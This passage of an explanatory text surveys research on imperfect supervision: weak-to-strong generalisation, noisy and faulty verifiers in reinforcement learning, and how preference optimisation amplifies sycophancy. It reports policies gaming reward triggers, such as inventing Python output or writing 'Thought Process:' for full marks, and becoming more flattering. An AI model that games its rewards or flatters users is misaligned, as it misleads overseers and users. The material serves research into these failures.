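Students could also learn the kinds of mistakes their supervisor made and apply them to new cases, without memorising particular examples. This often happened on the reward-model task when the student was much larger than its supervisor. The student's accuracy rose at first, then fell before it had seen all of the training data once.

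### Which errors a student inherits

A trained supervisor makes the same mistake every time it sees the same case, so theories that treat wrong labels as random flips don't describe it well. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) instead examine the cases around each mistake. Suppose a rule labels every film review that contains the word "incredible" as positive. It is right about nine reviews and wrong about a tenth, which calls the film an incredible waste of time. A student that has to treat the ten reviews alike will mark all of them positive, because that matches every label the rule gave. A student that groups reviews by meaning will put the tenth with other complaints, most of which are correctly labeled. It couldn't copy the mistake without getting those complaints wrong too, so it marks the review negative.

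Lang and colleagues prove that a student improves on its teacher when mislabelled cases have enough correctly labelled neighbours and the student usually gives neighbours the same answer. In their example of a student that learns only the teacher's rules, the teacher labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive and those containing "horrible" as negative. A classifier that only counts words can reproduce these labels perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words, but it then has no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither. The proof also doesn't apply when a bias affects a whole neighbourhood, because the mislabelled cases there lack correctly labelled neighbours. If customers overrate every chat in which the adviser claims long experience, the chats most similar to an overrated one are overrated too.

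*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) gives a sharper result for ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights. A small penalty leaves a lot of noise in the weights, while a large one biases them towards zero. A student trained on the teacher's outputs, with its own penalty, can do better than the teacher if the teacher's penalty was too small. If the teacher's penalty was at or above the best value, no choice of penalty lets the student do better. This is because the student's penalty can only shrink the weights further, which reduces noise but cannot correct weights that are already too small.

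This holds only when teacher and student use the same kind of penalty. Moniri and Hassani show that a student with a better-suited penalty can outperform even a well-tuned teacher, because the penalty adds information that the teacher's labels don't contain.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, asked which of several supervisors a given student should learn from. Their main case is a linear student fitted by least squares to unlimited labels from one or more supervisors. We can split a supervisor's error into a part that the student is able to represent and a part that it isn't. The student's average squared error is then

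A + (average square of the error it can represent),

where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The rest of the supervisor's error disappears.

In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. To see how this can happen, suppose that A is 2, that a supervisor's squared error of 5 consists of 4 from a liking for long chats and 1 from a weakness for flattery, and that the two kinds of error are unrelated. A student that can detect flattery but not length has a squared error of 2 + 1 = 3, while one that can detect length but not flattery has 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than its supervisor's.

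If the student could learn the target perfectly from correct labels, A is zero, and the student's improvement over the supervisor equals the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels. Li and Cai credit this result to a 2024 paper by Charikar and colleagues. It implies that such a student doesn't improve on its supervisor if it fits the supervisor's labels exactly.

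The most accurate supervisor is therefore not always the best one to learn from. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. The best supervisor can't be identified from unlabelled cases, because they show each supervisor's answers but not which answers are right. Li and Cai construct two situations in which each supervisor gives the same answers in both, but the best choice is reversed.

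A fairly small number of correct labels can be enough to decide how much weight to give each supervisor. With m supervisors and n correct labels coded as 1 and −1, a simple weighting method adds at most (m − 1)/n to the student's squared error on average, compared with the best weighting. For five supervisors and 400 labels, this bound is 0.01. It doesn't depend on how many features the student has, but it assumes a linear student and enough unlabelled data to know exactly how the supervisors' answers are related. Li and Cai tested their theory only on artificial data.

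### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

Delayed judgments and carefully considered ones are both harder to collect than judgments given on the spot. In *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the research organisation Ought gives the example of checking a politician's claim, where a single label might take five hours of research. Ought worked with researchers at Oxford on a plan to collect many quick judgments and a few slow ones, and train a model on both to predict the slow ones.

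Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. In one task, people estimated how likely it was that a statement such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg" was true, without looking anything up. They had 15 seconds for a first answer, another minute to revise it, and then three more minutes. In the other task, they judged whether political claims were true, with a search engine and up to eight minutes in total.

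Always guessing 50% predicted people's slow answers to the estimation questions with an average squared error of 0.138. The best model reduced this to 0.098. When Evans and colleagues hid all but about 3% of the slow judgments in the training data, the best model's error was 0.112, which preserved about two-thirds of the improvement. On the political claims, always guessing 50% gave an error of 0.137, and the best models reduced it only to 0.123 with all the slow judgments and 0.127 with few of them.

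Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test of the idea. Quick and slow answers were too similar, which made it easy to predict one from the other. Most people answered only a handful of questions, so real differences between them were hard to distinguish from noise. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the models of the time could not learn to tell from a question's wording how difficult people would find it. The model that did best on the estimation questions used neither the wording nor the identity of the person answering.

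They tested an imaginary model that had access to every correct answer and predicted that people would give it with full confidence. Its error on the estimation questions was 0.216, far worse than always predicting 50%. When the model also had people's average answer to true statements and to false ones, its error fell to 0.111. The correct answers help to predict people's judgments, but only when combined with information about how far those judgments fall short of the truth.

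Whether quick judgments can replace slow ones depends on how the two differ. If quick answers are just noisier, a model can treat them as extra labels and average out the noise. But Bago and colleagues found in *Fake news, fast and slow* (2020) that thinking for longer reduced people's belief in false headlines but not in true ones. A model trained mostly on quick answers would therefore learn to overestimate how believable people find false headlines after some thought.

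The shop can avoid this by using end-of-chat ratings in place of missing delayed ones and correcting for the average difference. Suppose it wants the average delayed rating for one type of chat. It has 300 chats rated both at the end and after delivery, and another 10,000 rated only at the end. It takes the average end-of-chat rating in the large set and adds the average change from the first rating to the second in the small set. If both sets are random samples of the same kind of chat, any bias in the end-of-chat ratings cancels.

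If each rating has a standard deviation of one star and the two have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the change is 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4. The variance of the estimate is then 0.4/300 + 1/10,000, or about 0.0014, the same as from about 700 delayed ratings alone. If the correlation were below 0.5, this simple correction would be noisier than using only the delayed ratings. Either way, any bias in the delayed ratings remains.

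### What a more capable learner can pick up

Goldberg's formulas could copy only what a weighted sum can express. If the psychologists overreacted to one combination of scores, the formulas left out that error, along with any real insight the psychologists had into combinations. A large neural network with enough ratings could learn both. A language model that reads whole chats could also learn that customers trust an adviser who mentions owning the same television, a pattern no formula based on the length of the chat would find.

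Greater capability can first reduce a student's error and then increase it, provided the student has enough data and trains until it fits the labels as well as it can. In the example of the supervisor with a squared error of 5, the student that detected only flattery had an error of 3, of which 2 came from its own limitations. A better student that could represent the target perfectly, but still couldn't detect length, would have an error of 1. A student able to represent everything would also copy the supervisor's liking for long chats, raising its error to 5.

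Real training usually stops well short of that. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to imitate them. Evidently, a model that can represent a bias won't necessarily learn it, at least from limited data.

Burns and colleagues doubt that this will hold for human judges. Their student models were unlikely to have learned what mistakes a small language model makes. Future models will probably know a great deal about human behaviour, including the mistakes people make, so a few thousand ratings may be enough to bring out a bias that the model can already represent. The experiment with the supervisor's opinion in the prompt is an exaggerated version of this, and there the larger model's ability barely helped.

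Burns and colleagues tried a remedy that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, even when it differs from the label. With their weakest supervisor and strongest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the supervisor's opinion was in the prompt, the average share recovered was only about 5%. The method also relies on the student's own answer being better than the label. A model that has learned a common human misconception from its training text would become more confident in it.

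Correct labels are a safer guide to when to stop training. On the language tasks, stopping where the student did best on correct labels recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than choosing the stopping point with the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, because they are interested in tasks where nobody can supply correct labels. But the shop can get correct labels for a few hundred chats by looking up whether the television has 8K resolution.

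## Reinforcement learning with rewards that are wrong at random or in a pattern

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the answers it is rewarded for, so training can lead it towards the reward's mistakes or away from them. To study this, most researchers use maths or programming problems, where they know the correct reward and can deliberately corrupt it and measure the damage. A verifier compares the final answer with an answer key, or runs the program on some tests, and gives a reward of 1 for right or 0 for wrong. Developers call training with these rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and use it to teach language models to reason. The verifiers are programs or other language models, so these experiments don't show directly how a policy responds to human judgments.

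### Comparing answers to the same question

A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same question.
2. The verifier marks each answer 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark, then divides by the standard deviation of the marks in the group. The result is the answer's advantage.
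4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If the policy writes eight answers and two are right, the average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight answers get the same mark, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from that question.

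### How random errors shrink the signal

Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier marks right, and let b be the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it marks wrong. Assume for now that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Right answers then get an average mark of 1 − b and wrong ones get a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b,

which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that tosses a coin has a J of 0.

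If a share s of the policy's answers are right, the average mark is

s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a = a + Js.

Subtracting this average from the expected marks gives

- for a right answer: (1 − b) − (a + Js) = J(1 − s)
- for a wrong answer: a − (a + Js) = −Js.

With a perfect verifier, these would be 1 − s and −s. The errors multiply both by J, so training still favours right answers as long as J is positive. When both error rates equal p, J is 1 − 2p, the same factor by which random flips shrink the margin in yes/no labels.

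For example, suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so J is 0.7. If a quarter of the answers are right, the average mark is 0.375. Right answers score on average 0.525 above that, which is 0.7 times the 0.75 margin they would have with a perfect verifier. In a large group, the standard deviation would be 0.484 with this verifier and 0.433 with a perfect one. Dividing by it gives a right answer an average advantage of about 1.08 instead of 1.73.

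Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when training repeats such updates many times. In the simplest version of their model, p is the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly, and it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. Everything after the minus sign is positive except possibly J. If J is above zero, wrong answers eventually disappear, however noisy the marks are. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is below zero, wrong answers take over. The formula also implies that learning is slow when p is close to 0 or 1, and impossible if the policy never produces a right answer.

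To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems while corrupting the marks at random. Before training, it solved 12.8% of the test problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 steps, the results were as follows:

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
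| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change at J = 0 is as sharp as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that noise changes only the speed of learning, so every run with a positive J should eventually reach the same accuracy. The experiment can't confirm this, because it ended while the noisier runs were still less accurate.

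At J = 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones, and the formula explains why. Few answers are right early in training, so a verifier that rejects 70% of the right ones gives almost every answer a 0. The marks then have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it enlarges the advantage of the few answers that get a 1. If every problem had a 12.8% chance of success and the groups were large, J/σ would be about 2.3 times as large for this verifier as for one that accepts 70% of wrong answers but never rejects right ones. Late in training, the formula gives a larger J/σ for the second verifier, so false negatives aren't always the less harmful error.

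With a KL penalty, noise also affects the long-run result of training. The penalty pulls the policy back towards its starting point, while the push towards right answers weakens as J falls. Rad and colleagues show that training settles where the two balance, so a noisier verifier leaves more wrong answers no matter how long training continues.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Published results on noisy rewards look contradictory. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped all the marks on a random 40% of maths questions. The model Qwen-2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, compared with 75.9% when the marks were correct. But when they flipped 30% for another model, Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy fell to zero. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026)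 reports little harm from moderate noise, while *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports substantial losses. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies and concluded that differences in the type of error and in how each team trained its model explain most such conflicts.

The difference between Qwen and Llama can't be due to J, which was 0.2 for Qwen and 0.4 for Llama and so should have made Llama's task easier. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models had learned before this training. In another experiment, they rewarded Qwen only for using phrases such as "first I need to", regardless of its answers. Its accuracy peaked at 70.2%, though it later fell because the model kept reasoning until it ran out of space. Training with correct marks raised accuracy only 5.6 percentage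 points above that peak, and flipping 40% of the marks removed 3.8 of those points. The result is therefore better evidence of how little Qwen's improvement depended on the marks than of how much noise a policy can tolerate.

The training data for Qwen models may also have included the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reconstructed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

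Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested the effect of earlier training directly. They replaced some correct answers in the answer key with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models continued to improve at maths and science with up to 70% of the key wrong, but Llama models did worse once half the key was wrong. Llama learned the wrong answers almost as quickly as the right ones, often with reasoning that didn't support them. The researchers then took a Llama model without instruction training, trained it on 52 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text, and showed it worked examples of reasoning. After this, it too could improve with 70% of the key wrong.

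A wrong answer key also has a different effect from flipped marks. For example, the right answer to a question might be 12, while the policy often answers 15. Flipping the marks rewards every answer except 12. A key of 15 rewards only 15, and does so every time the question comes up. If the key is 4,071 and the policy never gives that answer, every answer gets a 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong label active if the policy can produce it and inactive if it can't.

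Zhu and Kang used active labels, taken from a model's own mistakes. They found that at least 16% of the labels in an earlier, supposedly all-wrong dataset were correct, and removed them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on the remaining wrong labels than when trained on correct ones. It scored about the same when rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang also used random numbers as labels, most of which a policy would rarely produce, and accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below its starting level. A few inactive labels may therefore only waste the questions they are attached to, but an answer key made up entirely of them does harm.

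These losses are consistent with the finding that Qwen can improve with 70% of the answer key wrong. Rahman and colleagues mainly asked whether the model still improved, while Zhu and Kang measured how far it fell short of a model trained on correct labels. With half the labels wrong, the shortfall was a little over 3 points on MATH-500.

Plesner and colleagues studied errors that change each time a question comes up. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and scored each program by the share of tests it passed. When they flipped all the results for a group of answers with a probability of up to 20%, the final score was within 1 percentage point of the score with correct rewards. At 30%, it was about 2 points lower. The model still learns because these flips shrink the average advantage but don't reverse it. Flipping every result in a group reverses every advantage, so if this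 happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A, where A is the correct advantage.

Flipping each answer's mark separately did more damage than errors shared by the group. At a rate of 10%, separate errors lowered the best scores of two models by about 3 to 5 points, while shared errors lowered them by at most about 1.5 points. Most of these figures come from only one or two runs. Lv and colleagues had assumed the opposite. They expected separate flips only to slow training, so they did not test them.

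Dividing by the standard deviation helps explain the difference. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, flipping the whole group gives them all a 1, and every advantage is still zero. If each reward is instead flipped separately with a probability of 10%, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong answer gets a 1. If exactly one does, its advantage is 2.65, which is more than a right answer gets when two of the eight are right. These accidental rewards favour no particular answer, but they make training more erratic.

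A real verifier's errors don't change at random every time. Plesner and colleagues also used language models to predict whether each program would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the policy reached a best score of 0.871, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, it reached only 0.704, about half the improvement that real tests produced over the starting score of 0.487. It is therefore reasonable to call the larger verifier good enough, but not the smaller one.

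The effect of random errors also depends on the training method. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which independent random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, both of which can turn slow learning into a lower final score. It also left out clipping, a common limit on how far one update can change the policy. Adding clipping back recovered about 6 points in a short test.

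### Four courses of training on arithmetic

The policy can't learn to exploit the random errors above because it can't predict when one will occur. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors that depend on what the policy writes. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these exactly, so the researchers could track both the policy's true accuracy and the verifier's error rates throughout training. They set the difficulty so that the models got about 20% of answers right before training and about 90% after training with a perfect verifier.

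They then gave the verifier various faults. Some were random. Others made it reject right answers in a certain format or language, or accept wrong answers that were close enough or contained a certain word. Egashira and colleagues sort the results into four courses:

- **Ideal:** the verifier makes almost no errors, and the policy learns normally.
- **Delayed:** true accuracy rises more slowly but ends at a similar level.
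- **Plateau:** true accuracy rises, then levels off well below the ideal.
- **Collapse:** true accuracy eventually falls, sometimes almost to zero.

The table shows the share of new sums that each model got right after 500 steps:

| Fault in the verifier | Course | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ideal | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | Delayed | 82.2% | 87.4% |
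| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | Delayed | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that display an equation on its own line | Delayed | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | Plateau | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse | 0.6% | 2.0% |

OLMo hadn't fully caught up after random errors, so some delays were long. But the difference between random and systematic false positives was much larger. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by about 3 points, while accepting every answer that contained a particular word lowered it by 21 or 85 points, depending on the word.

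Systematic false negatives did little harm because the policy could avoid them. When the verifier rejected displayed equations, the models stopped writing them and went on learning arithmetic. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every right answer in English, so almost no right answers earned a reward at first. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat certain English words that made the language-identification program misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic, though after a longer delay. The policy can avoid such errors only if the verifier accepts right answers in some other form. Egashira and colleagues note that if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the policy can't learn that subject from its rewards.

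The plateaus occur because the algorithm compares answers within a group. With the verifier that accepted near misses, almost every wrong answer was earning a 1 by about step 50. Once all the answers in a group have the same mark, their advantages are zero, and training no longer pushes the policy toward more exact answers. Rewarding "Certainly" had a similar effect. The models put the word at the start of otherwise normal working, so they kept the arithmetic they had already learned, but training did little to improve it.

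The word "python" led the models to solve the problem by writing Python code and making up its output, since they couldn't run the code. The verifier gave the invented number full reward, so training reinforced this method until the models had almost stopped doing careful arithmetic.

### Which triggers a policy learns to use

A trigger is a word or other feature that sets off one of these errors. Egashira and colleagues relate its effect to its initial frequency and its conditional advantage. The initial frequency is the share of the policy's answers that contain the trigger before training. The conditional advantage is the average advantage those answers would have with a perfect verifier. In the earlier example, two of eight answers were right. If three of the eight contain a phrase and one of those three is right, the phrase's conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58) / 3, or 0.19.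 If all three are wrong, it is −0.58.

The researchers then ran about 60 more training runs with OLMo, using a different three-word phrase as the trigger in each. Four of them show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
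| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that tend to accompany right answers became more common as right answers did, and they caused a plateau whether they were common or rare at first. Phrases that tend to accompany wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common at first and did no harm if they were rare. In the "reason step by" run, the model ended up repeating the instructions without answering the question.

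The collapse of "reason step by" and the harmlessness of "let me verify" probably come from competition between two habits, using the trigger phrase and doing the arithmetic correctly. An answer containing the trigger always gets full marks, so its advantage is positive whenever another answer in the group fails. But with four answers per group and a trigger frequency of 5.9%, about 78% of groups don't contain the phrase. In those groups, training reinforces correct arithmetic, which tends to come without the phrase, so the phrase can disappear before the policy learns to rely on it. At a frequency of 12.8%, only 58% of groups don't contain the phrase.

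In Gupta and Joshi's summary, the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. Both quantities matter, but their product doesn't work as a score. For the four phrases, in the order of the table, the product is 0.033, 0.011, −0.008 and −0.017. The most negative product goes with a collapse, the slightly negative one with almost no loss, and both positive ones with a plateau. Egashira and colleagues keep the two quantities separate.

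The verifier's error rate at the start of training predicts the outcome even less well. At first the models rarely wrote "python", so J was close to 1, yet they collapsed. With the verifier that rejected English, the models learned even though J started near 0. J measures the verifier's errors on the answers the policy is currently writing, and both verifiers pushed the policy towards answers on which their error rates were very different. The derivation of J also treats all wrong answers alike, which is incorrect when a single word is enough to earn full reward.

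Making a verifier stricter can lower the trained model's accuracy. In one test, Egashira and colleagues first accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, then only those on one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start, but training with it led to lower final accuracy, especially for OLMo. Accepting errors in only one direction seems to have taught the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

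Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. This depends on the policy as well as the verifier. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so it learned normally despite the fault. Some triggers are also hard to produce. When the verifier accepted wrong answers only if their length fell within a certain range, most runs were just delayed.

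A trigger that works only some of the time disrupts learning less. When "python" earned a false mark 80% of the time, learning was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy learned almost normally. This is consistent with the average rewards. An invented answer that is accepted half the time earns 0.5 on average, while actually doing the arithmetic and being right 85% of the time earns 0.85. If the trigger always works, the invented answer earns 1, and doing the arithmetic can't earn more than that.

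Verifiers that nobody has sabotaged can also have exploitable errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a language model judged the answers and tended to approve any that opened like reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study, the tests for some programming problems accepted wrong programs, but the share accepted did not rise over 800 steps of training, and accuracy on new problems didn't suffer.

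Occasional accurate rewards can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one on every tenth step, and learning was then delayed instead of reaching a plateau. Preventing the "python" collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### From verifiers to delayed human judgments

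The derivation of J applies to any right/wrong mark, including one a person gives a month later. Suppose customers are satisfied after 80% of chats with sound advice and 50% of chats with poor advice, and that satisfaction otherwise depends only on chance. If satisfaction counts as a mark of 1, the false-negative rate is 20%, the false-positive rate is 50%, and J is 0.3. A policy trained on these marks should still learn to give sound advice, but more slowly.

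But group-relative training needs several answers to the same customer, each with its own outcome. The shop can't easily collect these, because a customer won't buy a separate television after each answer. It will probably have a predictor mark the new chats instead. When the predictor is wrong about a chat, it gives the same text the same wrong score every time, so the reassuring results for random errors no longer apply.

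Lv and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained reward models on people's ratings of how helpful answers were, then used those models to train Qwen. A policy trained with a reward model that was right 75% of the time did almost as well as one trained with an 85% accurate model. A policy trained with a 65% accurate model did much worse, losing to the best policy by a net 25% in comparisons. If that model's errors had been random and balanced, J would have been 0.3, higher than the 0.2 that Qwen tolerated in maths. The 65% accurate model also gave scores that were closer together, so the pattern of its errors may not be the only cause of the worse result.

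The plateaus and collapses may not carry over in the same form, because customers rarely give full marks for a single word. They are more likely to add half a star for a friendly opening. Once every chat has that opening, the half star cancels within each group, and differences in the quality of the advice still affect the advantages. A capped scale could bring the plateau back if most chats get five stars. Without a cap, the policy can keep adding whatever customers overrate, such as flattery.

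False negatives could do more harm with human judges than they did in arithmetic. Qwen could avoid the rejection of English by giving the same right answer in Chinese. But suppose customers give an AI adviser low ratings for truthfully saying that no television in the shop meets their needs. The adviser has no other honest answer, so it can avoid the low rating only by recommending a television that doesn't meet their needs.

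Delaying the rating removes some triggers and leaves others. A false claim about 8K resolution won't raise the rating from a customer who has checked the TV at home, but a warm manner may still raise it a month later. The shop can't tell from its old chats alone which triggers remain, because a habit that is rare in those chats may become common during training.

The delay also makes such a habit harder to catch. In the arithmetic experiment, the verifier that accepted near misses took about 50 steps to go from making some false positives to accepting almost every wrong answer. A shop that waits a month for ratings of new chats could finish training before the first rating arrives. But it can check the specifications of the recommended televisions immediately. Doing this for a sample of chats throughout training would show whether the advice stayed accurate as the predicted ratings rose.

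## How optimisation enlarges a small bias in human ratings

The faulty verifiers in the arithmetic experiments gave full marks to wrong answers. People's biases are often milder. A customer might rate a chat 0.2 points higher when the adviser agrees with something the customer said. But if the shop trains an adviser to raise the predicted rating, the adviser can go from agreeing occasionally to agreeing almost every time.

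### What a bonus of 0.2 does to a policy

Developers usually train the policy to get the highest average reward minus a KL penalty. Suppose that the starting model gives answer y to some request with probability p₀(y) and the trained policy gives it with probability p(y). The policy then maximises

Σ p(y) r(y) − k Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p₀(y)),

where r(y) is the reward and k is the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model.

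Adding a little probability to answer y changes this total at the rate r(y) − k log(p(y)/p₀(y)) − k. At the optimum, this rate must be the same for every answer, because otherwise the policy could gain by shifting probability from one answer to another. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/k) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/k) and rescales. The odds of one answer against another grow by a factor of exp(gap/k), where the gap is the difference between their rewards.

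Now suppose that the starting model agrees with a user's mistaken belief in 10% of its answers, and that the reward model scores all its answers equally except for a bonus of 0.2 for agreeing. With k = 0.05, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of exp(4), or about 55. They go from 1:9 to about 6:1, so the policy agrees 86% of the time. The result depends heavily on k:

| Penalty strength k | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Share of answers that agree |
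|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.02 | 22,000 | over 99.9% |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.2 means raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. A developer looking through a few dozen comparisons could easily attribute that preference to chance.

The bonus matters less when raters can see that the other answer is better. If raters add 0.3 points for quality to the answer that corrects the user, that answer leads by 0.1 despite the bonus, and with k = 0.05 the share of agreeing answers falls to 1.5%. If they add only 0.1 points, the agreeing answer leads by 0.1, and its share rises to 45%.

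### Amplified flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to explain why language models often become more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with a user's false belief, after training on human preferences. Let g be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. They prove that optimisation changes the average of g by

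Cov(g, exp(r/k)) / E[exp(r/k)],

where both the covariance and the average run over the starting model's answers. They write β for 1/k, so in their paper a larger β means stronger optimisation. Other papers often use β for k itself, which reverses the meaning.

If a share s of the starting model's answers agree, the change equals

s(1 − s)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/k) among the agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among the rest. In the example, s is 0.1, m₁ is 54.6 and m₀ is 1, so the change is 0.76, which takes the share from 10% to 86%. The factor s(1 − s) protects a model that is already sure of its facts. If it starts by agreeing once in 10,000 answers, the same bonus raises the share only to about 0.5%.

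When optimisation is weak, whether a group of answers becomes more or less common depends only on which group has the higher average reward. Strong optimisation gives more weight to a few very high scores. Suppose that every correcting answer scores 0, while 95% of agreeing answers score −0.1 and the other 5% are so charming that they score 0.5. Agreeing answers average −0.07, and under weak optimisation (k = 1) their share falls slightly, from 10% to 9.5%. Under strong optimisation (k = 0.1) it rises to 46%, because the policy learns to produce the charming answers. A developer who tested only k = 1 would have concluded that training reduces flattery.

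Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap back to the raters. For every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' preferences, the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive. That average depends on how strong the preferences are, as well as on which answer raters prefer in most pairs. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94, or about −0.11. The reward model then scores correcting answers higher on average, although raters slightly prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs.

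To see how common such gaps are, the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

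The next test used best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. This optimises the output without changing the model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured endorsement and fell on the rest. This test is more convincing than the first because the model wrote its answers without instructions to endorse or correct anything. On most of these questions, stronger optimisation made the model more truthful, so the usual summary, that optimising for human approval produces flattery, is too simple. Still, the model was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

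Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that the second cause is strongest when users rate the answers to their own questions, as the shop's customers do.

The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers on questions where the user is wrong. The smallest penalty that stops optimisation from increasing agreement is k log(m₁/m₀). In the first example this is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, which cancels the bonus and keeps the share at 10%. The penalty won't bring the share below its starting level. It also requires a detector of agreement and a way to know that the user is wrong. The policy can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too, perhaps by endorsing a belief through what it leaves out.

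### Picking the luckiest error

The reward in these formulas is fixed, but it came from a limited number of ratings, so optimisation can exploit any random error that remains in it.

The simplest case has no reward model at all. Suppose the shop has 100 possible answers to one question, a single rater scores each of them once, and the shop uses the answer with the highest score. The winner is probably a good answer, but it has probably also had a generous rating. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves with standard deviations s_u and s_e, error accounts on average for

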